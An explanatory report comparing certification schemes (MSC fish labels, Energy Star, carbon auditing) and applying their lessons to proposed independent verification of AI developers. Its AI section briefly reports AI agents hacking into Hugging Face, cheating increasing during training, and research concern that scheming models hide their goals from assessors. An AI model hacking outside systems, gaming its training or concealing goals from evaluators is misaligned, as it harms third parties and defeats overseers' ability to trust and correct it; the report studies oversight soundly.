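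### How a fishery passes

The World Wildlife Fund and Unilever founded the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in 1997. Unilever was then one of the world's largest seafood processors and wanted to buy all its fish from sustainable sources by 2005. The MSC became an independent non-profit in 1999. It grew slowly until 2006, when Walmart promised to buy all its wild-caught fish from certified fisheries within about five years. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues, 2010) counts six fisheries certified from 2000 to 2004 and 94 by 2010. The MSC's *Fishing for the future* (2026) counts 738 fisheries, with 20.6% of the world's wild marine catch, though these figures include fisheries still under assessment, suspended or in an improvement programme.

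An assessment firm scores each fishery on three principles: the health of the fish stock, the effect on the ecosystem and the quality of management. Each principle has several indicators, scored out of 100. The fishery needs at least 60 on every indicator and an average of at least 80 on every principle. If an indicator scores between 60 and 80, the firm can set a condition that the fishery raise it to 80 within five years.

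Suppose a principle has four equally weighted indicators, and a fishery scores 95, 90, 70 and 65. The average is exactly 80, so the fishery passes, with conditions on the last two indicators. If the assessor had given 85 instead of 90, the average would have been 78.75 and the fishery would have failed.

The fishery chooses and pays the firm that makes these judgments. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) gives the MSC's estimate that most certifications cost between $15,000 and $120,000. A successful certification also brings the firm more work, because certified fisheries need annual audits and a full reassessment after five years. The MSC earns nothing from the assessments, but its income from licensing the label rose from 7% of its budget in 2006 to 49% in 2011, so it too had a growing financial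 interest in fisheries being certified.

### The 2010 critique

Jacquet and Pauly, fisheries researchers at the University of British Columbia, published their article in *Nature* with four other marine scientists. Two of the six had advised the MSC when it was starting up. The six accepted that some certified fisheries, such as Alaska salmon, met or exceeded the MSC's principles, but thought many others did not.

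Jacquet and colleagues' main example was the largest certified fishery, for pollock in the eastern Bering Sea. Its spawning stock fell by 64% between 2004 and 2009, but an assessor still recommended recertifying it. The MSC expected the stock to rebound. The Pacific hake fishery was certified in 2009, although the population had fallen by 89% since a peak in the late 1980s. A steep fall doesn't prove that a fishery is badly run, since fish numbers vary naturally and any later year looks bad compared with a peak. But the MSC's rules allowed a depleted stock to qualify if the fishery was run in a way that "demonstrably leads" to recovery, and Jacquet and colleagues wanted fisheries to get the label only once they were actually sustainable.

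The critique also included objections to what the standard left out. Much of the certified Antarctic krill catch became feed for farmed fish, pigs and chickens, a use the assessment rules did not cover. This is a disagreement about what the label should mean, so even a perfectly strict assessor would have reached the same result.

Some retailers applied their own stricter rules. The supermarket chain Waitrose refused to sell certified New Zealand hoki because the fishery dragged nets along the seabed.

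### Nineteen objections

The MSC lets outsiders challenge a certification before it becomes final, an option that few of the carbon programmes' buyers or critics had. In the procedure that Christian and colleagues describe, an objector had to file within 15 days of the assessor's final report and pay a fee of up to £15,000 (£5,000 from August 2010). After an objection was filed, the MSC appointed an independent adjudicator, usually a lawyer, who could send the assessment back to the assessor for reconsideration.

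By the end of 2012, groups had filed 19 objections to Marine Stewardship Council certifications, and only one had stopped a certification. In three of the other cases, the objectors withdrew because of the cost, settled with the fishery or never paid the fee. The 17 certified fisheries that had faced objections made up 12% of certified fisheries with data, but they landed 35% of the certified catch by weight. Bering Sea pollock accounted for more than half of that 35%.

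The successful objection came from Marine Scotland, a government body, and concerned Faroese mackerel. The stock moves between the waters of several countries, and the Faroe Islands had left the international negotiations and set their own catch limit.

The low success rate of one in 19 partly reflects what the adjudicator had to decide. The MSC stated that the procedure was for finding errors by the assessor, not for reassessing the fishery. An objector could point to a serious procedural irregularity, a mistake about an important fact or a failure to consider important information. If the complaint was simply that a score was too high, the objector had to show that "no reasonable certification body could have reached such a decision".

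That test is hard to meet when experts disagree. If reasonable specialists would score an indicator anywhere from 60 to 85, an objection won't overturn an 85, even if most of them would give it 70. A fishery can therefore pick a firm that tends to score near the top of the range.

In the hake fishery, for example, managers were supposed to keep the stock at 40% of its unfished size, reduce catches steadily if it fell below that, and close the fishery at 10%. The stock was already below 40% when the assessment began in 2007. Scientists produced several plausible estimates of its size in 2008, and the review panel preferred the higher ones. Managers then set the highest catch limits ever, and Canadian scientists wrote a minority report against them.

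A new stock assessment in 2009 supported the minority. The objectors complained that the assessor had ignored it, but the adjudicator ruled that the assessor was entitled to do so because the new figures had appeared during certification. The adjudicator also reasoned that the figures projected a fall only to the lower limit, which the MSC's rules allowed. Later estimates still put the stock below its target, though not in danger of collapse.

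An objection to certifying a Canadian swordfish fishery concerned the other species it caught. Its boats, which used long lines of baited hooks, caught about 20,000 swordfish a year, along with roughly 100,000 sharks, 1,200 loggerhead turtles and 170 leatherback turtles. Observers covered only 5% of the fishing. The fishery narrowly passed the ecosystem principle, with six conditions. Harpoon fishermen in the same area, who caught only swordfish, had a perfect score on that principle. They had sought certification partly to show customers that their fish was better, but both fisheries received the same label.

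Christian and colleagues conclude that the MSC's principles are too lenient and leave assessors too much discretion. Several of them worked for organisations that had filed the objections, including Greenpeace, Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, so they were in effect reviewing cases their own side had lost. The 19 cases also can't show how many of the certified fisheries deserved to fail, because objectors presumably chose the fisheries that worried them most and the fee kept other complaints out.

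The MSC defended its leniency as deliberate. It regards a score of 80 as global best practice and certifies fisheries that score lower on some indicators because it wants them to improve, which is reasonable if they do. In response to a complaint that courts had found the managers of Alaskan pollock in breach of the law, it said its standard required "respect for laws" rather than perfect compliance, a distinction that would surprise most people who buy the fish.

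### Are certified stocks healthier?

Researchers can also test the label by assessing the fish stocks instead of the paperwork. They usually compare a stock's size with the size that would produce the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that could continue indefinitely. *Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers*, a 2012 study, compared 45 certified stocks with 179 uncertified ones. It found that 74% of the certified fisheries were above that size, compared with 44% of the others.

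In the same year, Froese and Proelss, two critics of the MSC, had found that 31% of certified stocks were overfished, which sounds like the opposite result. Most of the disagreement was over the meaning of "overfished". Froese and Proelss used the word for any stock below the yardstick. The MSC called such a stock "depleted" and reserved "overfished" for stocks below about half the yardstick. If the yardstick for a stock is 100,000 tonnes and 70,000 remain, Froese and Proelss would count it as overfished and the MSC would not. The MSC's own figures put 27% of 45 certified stocks in the depleted group, close to Froese and Proelss's 31%. The MSC's figures also showed that boats were catching fish too fast in 16% of the stocks.

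Roughly a quarter to a third of certified stocks were smaller than they should have been, and uncertified stocks were doing considerably worse. The label did not mean that every certified stock was in good shape, but shoppers who used it to choose between two packets were probably better off.

The latest comparison of this kind, *Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries have higher relative abundance* (2022), used the lower limit that the MSC prefers. About 9% of certified stocks were below that limit, against 26% to 33% of uncertified ones. The sample included 80 certified stocks and more than 90 others, according to the MSC's *Fish stocks more abundant when targeted by fisheries certified as sustainable*. For comparison, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classified 35.5% of more than 2,600 stocks as overfished in a 2025 report cited by the MSC (2025), though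 its definition of overfished may differ from the limit used in the 2022 paper.

None of this shows that certification made the stocks healthier. Fisheries go through a confidential trial assessment before the full one, and some then drop out. The 2012 study found that fisheries that went on to be certified were catching fish at 67% of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, compared with 92% for those that dropped out. The process seems to have selected fisheries that were already in better condition. Certified stocks had also grown by 46% in ten years, compared with 9% for the rest, but most of the fisheries were uncertified for much of that decade.

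A 2011 study that the MSC commissioned from MRAG, one of its assessment firms, followed fisheries after certification. On the indicator for stock health, 9% of fisheries rose from a score below 80 to 80 or more, and another 9% fell from 80 or more to below 80. MRAG attributed the falls to changes in the scoring method, and thought fisheries made most of their improvements before certification, in order to qualify. The MSC now counts 213 improvements that benefited stocks or their management, made by certified fisheries over three years.

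Doubts about whether certification changed anything matter less for this label than for a carbon credit, because the label means only that a fishery meets the standard.

### Fifteen products that didn't exist

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created Energy Star in 1992, and the Department of Energy joined four years later. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models in over 60 categories, and these models were generally 10% to 25% more efficient than federal law required. Federal agencies had to buy labelled or similarly efficient products, and many labelled products qualified for tax credits or rebates, so a false label could cost both taxpayers and customers money.

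In June 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, began testing how easily a dishonest manufacturer could get the Energy Star label. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and nobody from the programme telephoned or visited. Each company could then download the logo before it had any approved products.

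The investigators submitted 20 invented products to Energy Star, with claimed efficiency figures that met its requirements. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two and had not responded about the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day.

The most famous of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock with the model name "Black Gold". It was 18 inches high, about the size of a small generator, and the application described it as "surprisingly quiet". The investigators had submitted it through an automated system that flagged applications for human review only if the figures looked unusual. The clock's figures were plausible, and EPA officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description.

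Jonathan Meyer, one of the investigators, told Graham in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* that the team had submitted ordinary products first and odder ones only after those got through. The refrigerator is the more worrying result, because careful reading of the form would have exposed only the clock.

Unusual submissions weren't always rejected either. The investigators claimed that their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the official list. An official asked whether the figure was right, the fake company said yes by email, and the programme approved the dehumidifier. The programme also approved an air cleaner, although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

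What mattered most was whether the rules for a category required independent evidence:

| Rule for the category | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manufacturer's word sufficient (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |

An independent test protected the label only when someone contacted the tester. The two rejected products were a ventilating fan and a light bulb. The investigators claimed that a named testing institute had tested the fan, but officials checked with the institute and found that it hadn't. But when the investigators left out the safety laboratory file number required for the air cleaner, officials accepted an email assuring them that it met the standard.

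Four products are too few to measure how well such checks work, and the investigation doesn't show how many real manufacturers were cheating. It also couldn't test what happened after a product went on sale, because its products were never sold. Officials pointed out that they tested some products from shops and that manufacturers tested their competitors' models. Complaints by competitors had led to action against LG over some refrigerators. But the EPA's inspector general had warned in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification worked. The legal threat on the application forms also cited the wrong title of the US Code.

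### Testing after 2011

Since 2011, an EPA-recognised laboratory must test a product and an outside certification body must approve it before the manufacturer can use the Energy Star label. Energy Star lists more than 20 such bodies and over 500 laboratories. A manufacturer's own laboratory can still run the test if an outsider supervises, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

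Each year, the certification bodies also test a share of the models already on sale. The EPA can choose up to half of the models to be tested, for instance because of past failures or a competitor's complaint, and the certification bodies pick the rest at random. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing for Certification Bodies* (2024) calls for one test if the model's original approval was based on one. If the approval was based on several tests, the certification body obtains four units and tests one. If that unit misses the requirement by 5% or more, the laboratory tests the other three and uses statistics to decide whether the model has failed. A manufacturer can dispute a failure before the EPA removes the label.

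Manufacturers still pay for all this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). The Department of Energy pays separately to test products it has reason to suspect. As under Gujarat's reformed scheme, the tested companies fund much of the system but can't control which results are rechecked.

In 2023, laboratories tested 1,218 models and the EPA disqualified 74, which it reports as 94% compliance (EPA, *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products*, 2024). The compliance rate for all labelled products may be higher, since the sample included models that officials had picked because they looked suspicious.

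Failure rates also differed widely between product categories. Laboratories tested only 132 lighting products, but 45 of the 74 disqualified models were lighting products. This suggests a failure rate of about a third for lighting, compared with less than 3% for everything else. These rates are rough because some of the disqualified models may have failed in an earlier year's tests.

Closer supervision had helped with compact fluorescents, an older kind of bulb. From 2013, companies whose bulbs came from a factory with many failures had to have more of that factory's models tested, and ENERGY STAR reports that disqualifications then fell meaningfully. The EPA ended the specifications for most lamps and light fittings on 31 December 2024 because lighting in general had become efficient, so the category with the most failures has largely left the programme.

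Overall compliance had barely changed in a decade. ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) reports that products certified by a heating and cooling trade association had a compliance rate of 97.2% in 2012, four points above the Energy Star average, implying an average of about 93%. The association was advertising its own success, and the products it certifies may be easier to get right than light bulbs. Still, an industry body did well at certifying its own industry's products when others could retest them.

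### Energy Star in 2026

Nearly 90% of American households recognise the Energy Star label, according to Reott's *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* (2026). The Trump administration considered abolishing the programme, according to Marshall's *EPA hands Energy Star to DOE* (2026), but Congress provided at least $33 million for it in the 2026 budget. On 3 March 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy agreed that the latter would take over the lead. They published a transition plan on 28 August, and EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026) gives July 2027 as the completion date. Staff cuts have already slowed the certification of new products, according to Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026).

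The EPA has also not worked on updating the specifications since early 2025, which is a less visible problem. The programme normally reviews a specification once about half of the products sold in a category qualify, or about 35% for home appliances. Without those reviews, ordinary products catch up with the requirement, so the label becomes less informative each year even if laboratories test every refrigerator correctly.

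### A refrigerator and a fish stock

Anyone with a suitable laboratory can buy a labelled refrigerator and measure how much electricity it uses. The EPA, a competitor and a consumer magazine should all get about the same answer, and one re-test costs little compared with the sales at stake. So even a laboratory paid by manufacturers runs a real risk of being caught if it approves refrigerators that don't meet the standard.

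The measurement depends on an agreed procedure. LG and the Department of Energy went to court over how to test some LG refrigerators, and GAO mentions findings that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate test results. But people can settle such disputes by writing a better procedure and running the test again.

Parts of the MSC's system are just as easy to check, without an adjudicator having to decide whether a mistake was reasonable. Researchers bought 36 pieces of toothfish with the MSC label and analysed their DNA. Three were another species, and some of the others did not come from the certified population.

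Nobody can count the stock in this way. Scientists estimate its size with models, and in the hake case they produced several defensible estimates in one year. A second survey adds information, but it may show that the first team was wrong even though it had been careful. The 2022 study found eight stocks that had been certified at some point and were classed as overfished in 2017 or 2018. All had entered the programme when the scientific advice put fishing within sustainable limits. Scientists later lowered their estimates of these stocks, and the fisheries' certification was suspended.

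Those suspensions show that the MSC acts on new evidence. They are little help in judging the assessors, because a careful firm could have certified all eight, and a lenient firm may go unnoticed if a doubtful stock recovers.

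## Private certification of AI developers: who would choose, pay and answer for the certifier

Nobody can yet test the safety of an advanced AI model as reliably as they can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, and most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the company that built it. Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield argue in Fortune (2026) that the public has no independent way to tell AI companies with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones.

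Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants governments to license private bodies to check AI developers. American legislators call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). Connecticut has passed a law to try the idea, and a bill in Congress would make these checks compulsory for the largest developers. Some developers have already volunteered for assessment by outsiders.

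### The case for private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* sets out Hadfield's version, in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government holds the regulators to its standards. The paper has a co-author at Anthropic, one of the companies that would come under such oversight.

Supporters of private certification argue that legislators and officials understand AI models less well than developers do, and that detailed rules soon go out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit, has written model legislation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, it proposes that government specify the result, such as an accident rate or a risk threshold, and leave the methods to others. Under this scheme, competing verifiers would keep improving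 their methods as the technology changed.

Hadfield argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the government couldn't just hire experts and run the tests itself, because the tests don't exist yet. Researchers can probe a model and learn a lot, but they can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access developers will grant. She expects a market for verification to bring money and talent into the field.

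Carbon markets give only weak support to the hope that demand for certification will lead certifiers to develop better tests. Demand for audits kept dozens of auditing firms in business, but academic researchers, not auditors, developed the comparisons that exposed inflated baselines. However, standard-setters told carbon auditors which rules to apply, whereas independent verification organizations (IVOs) would design their own tests and would have more reason to improve them.

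Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation has proposed a voluntary version, which he calls private governance and compares to bank supervision. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a developer that met a licensed body's standards could not be sued when customers misused its models. Fathom has suggested a weaker protection, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, in which courts would presume that a verified company had taken extra care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

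Fathom no longer wants participation to be voluntary where the possible harm is catastrophic. It also concedes, in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one. Companies that seek a certificate voluntarily may want one that customers respect, while companies that are required to have one may just want whichever is easiest to get.

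### What the bills would do

| | Federal FRONTIER Act | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In committee | Failed | Law; starts October 2027 |
| What the certifier checks | Whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe are adequate | Whether the developer meets a private body's standards | Whether a model meets the IVO's own state-approved definition of acceptable risk |
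| Who chooses the certifier | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The developer, from up to five IVOs |
| Who pays | Not specified; probably the developer | Probably the developer | Not specified; probably the developer |
| Legal protection for the developer | None in the verification rules | A shield from injury and damage claims | The developer can use the certificate as evidence in some lawsuits |
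| If the certifier was wrong | It can lose its licence but is almost immune from lawsuits | The shield would have limited what injured people could recover | It can lose the state's approval |

The entries on payment follow the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which concludes that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers under these frameworks.

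#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reserves its strictest rules for developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO, and the process would run as follows:

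1. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan to the Commerce Department with the tests, measures and methods it proposes to use. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't shelve a bad one.
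4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model.

A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helped someone build a weapon or escaped its developer's control. Precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk of catastrophe. The bill sets no upper limit on that risk, so a verifier could accept a higher risk from a more useful model. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

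The bill also requires a simpler yearly audit of a larger group of developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor but may not pay more for a good result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

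Illinois has already enacted a similar law. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of policy news, reports that from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The FRONTIER Act could displace this law because it would bar states from imposing new audit duties on developers.

Such an audit can show that a company kept promises it wrote itself. Even carbon auditors worked from rules that a separate standard-setter had written. This is why Hadfield and Fathom want IVOs to test the models directly, which they compare to crash-testing a car.

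Under the FRONTIER Act, injured people could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. If an incident destroyed $2 billion of property without seriously hurting anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had deliberately lied. Some protection makes sense, since few organisations would take on the work if one error could bankrupt them. The developer would still be liable under ordinary law, and a company with billions in revenue is easier to hold to account than the small firm behind Kariba. But a catastrophe could cause more damage than even a large developer could pay for.

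#### The states

California's SB 813 would have offered developers the most. According to the Institute for Law and AI, a developer that met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general would have been shielded from tort liability, the ordinary duty to compensate people for injury or damage. The bill failed this session, but the institute expects similar proposals to return. Under such a law, a mistaken certificate would both approve an unsafe product and make it harder for injured people to recover their losses.

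On 27 May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed an AI law that included a pilot programme for IVOs, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). A second law replaced the pilot's rules with similar ones, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, and the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs.

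Each applicant chooses which harms to cover and proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and ways to measure it. The department can reject a weak proposal, but the law doesn't require the five definitions to match. One IVO could tolerate twice as many harmful answers from a chatbot as another, and both could call the chatbot verified. Buyers of eco-labelled goods also face labels that apply different standards.

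A developer sued by a private party for injury or property damage may show the certificate to the court if the case concerns a risk the certificate covers. It can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency, or in any case if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO had required. These limits make the Connecticut certificate much less valuable than California's shield, and less harmful if it is wrong.

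The department may withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts, which leaves little time to learn whether verified models cause less harm than others.

Virginia has only commissioned a study of independent verification organizations (IVOs). The bill as introduced would have created a state licence for IVOs, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026), but legislators changed it to direct a state commission to examine the idea. The commission received $25,000 for the work (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), and its report is due by 1 November 2026, according to BillTrack50.

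### Assessors already inside the companies

Some developers already let outside assessors see private information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has staff working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has also embedded outside assessors.

Developers typically grant such access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

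Embedded assessors write reports but don't issue a certificate, and their findings give the developer no protection in court. If they miss something, they risk their reputations and perhaps their access. Ball's comparison with bank supervision doesn't fit these arrangements well, because the AI developers chose their assessors and agreed on the terms, while a bank examiner is there by law and the bank can't remove them.

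Those terms can determine what an assessor finds. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT reports that three METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' communications from about 1,300 transcripts. The scope they agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. In its own analysis, OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible. Outsiders therefore had only the company's account of why the agents acted as they did.

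Apollo Research wants assessors to examine the training process as well as the finished model. It is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Apollo expects signs of scheming to peak partway through training and then disappear, either because the model has learned to hide them or because later training has removed them. An assessor who sees only the final version could miss them. Apollo has a stake in the proposal because it intends to conduct such assessments itself, but the OpenAI case shows that the gap exists.

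#### A test that the developer can't see

Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI accepts no cash from leading AI companies or their executives, but it does accept free use of several companies' models. In August 2026 it published a pilot evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The pilot dealt with a practical obstacle to independent testing.

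An evaluator normally sends test questions to a model through the developer's own system, so the developer can see the questions and could train its next model to answer them. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own computers, but developers are afraid to hand over a valuable model. For the pilot, the encrypted questions and the model went into a sealed part of Google's cloud that would run only code both sides had approved. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's inner workings hidden from AVERI. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

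The seal still relied partly on trusting Google, because AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services confirmed that the sealed computer was running properly. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, so the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini was. The pilot does show that a developer can submit to a test without seeing the questions, which would make a certificate harder to game.

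#### What an ISO certificate attests

Developers can also buy an established commercial certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation chooses and pays a certification firm, which audits it and returns every year while the three-year certificate is valid.

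Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate from the auditing firm Schellman. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, which also accredits carbon auditors, had accredited Schellman.

The certificate confirms that, within a stated scope, the company's management system meets the standard. It doesn't certify that any model is safe or that the remaining risk is below a particular level. A company could assess a serious risk carefully, record it, assign someone to watch it and still release the model, all in line with the standard. The certificate gives no immunity from lawsuits, and if the auditor made a mistake, the usual remedy is to suspend or withdraw the certificate. Customers who treat it as an assessment of the product would be making the same mistake as shoppers who think a fish label covers more than its standard does.

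### Insurers instead of referees

The Institute for Law and AI objects that a verifier chosen and paid by developers has a financial reason to be lenient. Giles and Coglianese described the same conflict among carbon auditors, and the Gujarat trial showed how much false reporting it can permit. Paying the same fee for good and bad results, as the FRONTIER Act requires for compliance audits, would only partly remove that incentive, because a lenient report might still help the verifier win the next contract.

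The pressure could be even stronger in AI because certifiers would have so few clients. Verra's auditors could spread their work over more than 2,000 projects, but only a handful of companies are likely to meet the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold. If six developers paid equal fees and each IVO certified two of them, an IVO would lose half its income when one client left.

The institute would rather require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that judged a developer too leniently would have to pay for the resulting harm from its own capital, so it would have a reason to investigate properly and charge careless developers more. Neither Verra nor the auditors at Kariba had to pay for the credits they wrongly approved.

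Insurers may also take into account safety benefits that their customers ignore. In another post for the Institute for Law and AI, Cristian Trout gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gains nothing from that. A company that insures the whole street does gain, so it has more reason to pay for fire safety. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems, so he has a stake in the argument.

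For insurance to have this effect, insurers must be able to judge the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, how the customers control them or whether claimed safeguards exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never built a system for checking their customers' security. Some insurers want less exposure to AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

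An insurer may also be too small to have enough financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the insurer can pay out at most $5 billion before it fails. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would save society an expected $50 million a year but the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

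Trout (2024) proposes avoiding this by having the government insure against AI disasters. Developers above a computing threshold would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. He recommends estimating the risk from the computing power used, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Computing power is easier to measure than risk, but if it were the only factor, a careful and a careless developer would pay the same for equally large models. California's use of regional averages for forest offsets had a similar weakness.

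The buffer pools behind forest credits are the nearest environmental equivalent to compulsory insurance. Every project had to contribute, but Verra declined to use its pool to cover credits issued on bad baselines, and California's pool was too small to cover a century of fires. An AI insurance law would have to state whether the policy covers a certifier's mistake, and base premiums on losses much larger than any so far.

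### Safeguards for paid auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues accept that private auditors will do much of the work and propose ways to make them trustworthy. The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, some of whom would benefit if auditing grew, though the authors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation.

They define an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by outsiders with deep access to private information. They also propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit can establish. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and at level 2 auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and nobody can yet perform an audit at level 3 or 4. AI auditors today may therefore be open to deception,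 as Energy Star was when GAO submitted invented products.

The table lists their main safeguards. The right-hand column is an inference from the environmental cases, not part of their proposal.

| Proposed safeguard | Closest environmental precedent |
|---|---|
| Accredit auditors | Carbon auditors needed accreditation, yet most of Verra's approved firms had audited at least one seriously over-credited project |
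| Disclose financial ties | Buyers could already learn that carbon developers paid their auditors, and over-crediting continued |
| Require a waiting period before people move between AI companies and auditors | Gujarat's old scheme limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and false readings were still common |
| Use standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor | Gujarat's reform went further and assigned auditors at random |
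| Find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on clients | Gujarat first paid auditors from a central pool, and later made plants pay a fixed fee |
| Create an official body to audit the auditors | Engineers re-checked readings in Gujarat, and laboratories re-test Energy Star products bought from shops |
| Let conclusions lapse when the system changes | The MSC suspended fisheries after new stock estimates, but retired Kariba credits remained valid |

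The first three safeguards are the easiest to adopt, but similar measures did not prevent serious failures on their own. They may still have prevented other failures, since nobody knows how carbon auditors would have behaved without accreditation. The evidence is stronger for random assignment, independent payment and re-checks, but Gujarat introduced them together, so adopting only one might achieve much less.

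Brundage and colleagues are least specific about payment, saying that alternatives urgently need to be explored. MINT reports that when someone asked Brundage on X about AVERI's pilot, he went further and raised the possibility of pooled industry funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". Gujarat now uses much the same rule. It would need to be adapted for AI, because there are very few qualified auditors and a random draw might often pick the same firm or one with a conflict of interest.

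Developers disagree about how evaluators should be selected. According to Fathom, Anthropic has called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let each developer hire its own outside auditor. Anthropic would also let the government block a model that outside assessors find too dangerous, while OpenAI would limit the government to advising.

The official body that Brundage and colleagues propose would resemble the nonprofit that oversees American financial auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The carbon market's Integrity Council reviews standard-setters' rules but doesn't repeat their audits. A body for AI would need enough staff and access to redo at least some assessments, or it would have to rely almost entirely on the reports it received.

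### Would the threat of losing a licence be enough?

Fathom answers the conflict-of-interest objection by pointing to the government's role. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, it praises the bill for setting one public standard, letting verifiers compete over methods and allowing the government to revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. A verifier would then have more to lose from a bad approval than from displeasing a client.

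Under the bill, an IVO must lose its licence if models it verified fail to meet the required level of protection, unless it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. Carbon auditors faced a much weaker threat. Verra suspended a few, but the firms that had approved Kariba kept auditing.

But someone has to discover the failure. Suppose a developer with a careful verifier has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year, and one with a lenient verifier has a 2% chance. After five years, the lenient verifier would still have a 90% chance of a clean record. Waiting for disasters would be a slow and harmful way to identify bad verifiers. Smaller incidents would give earlier evidence if developers reported them honestly, and the bill requires developers to report serious ones within 72 hours.

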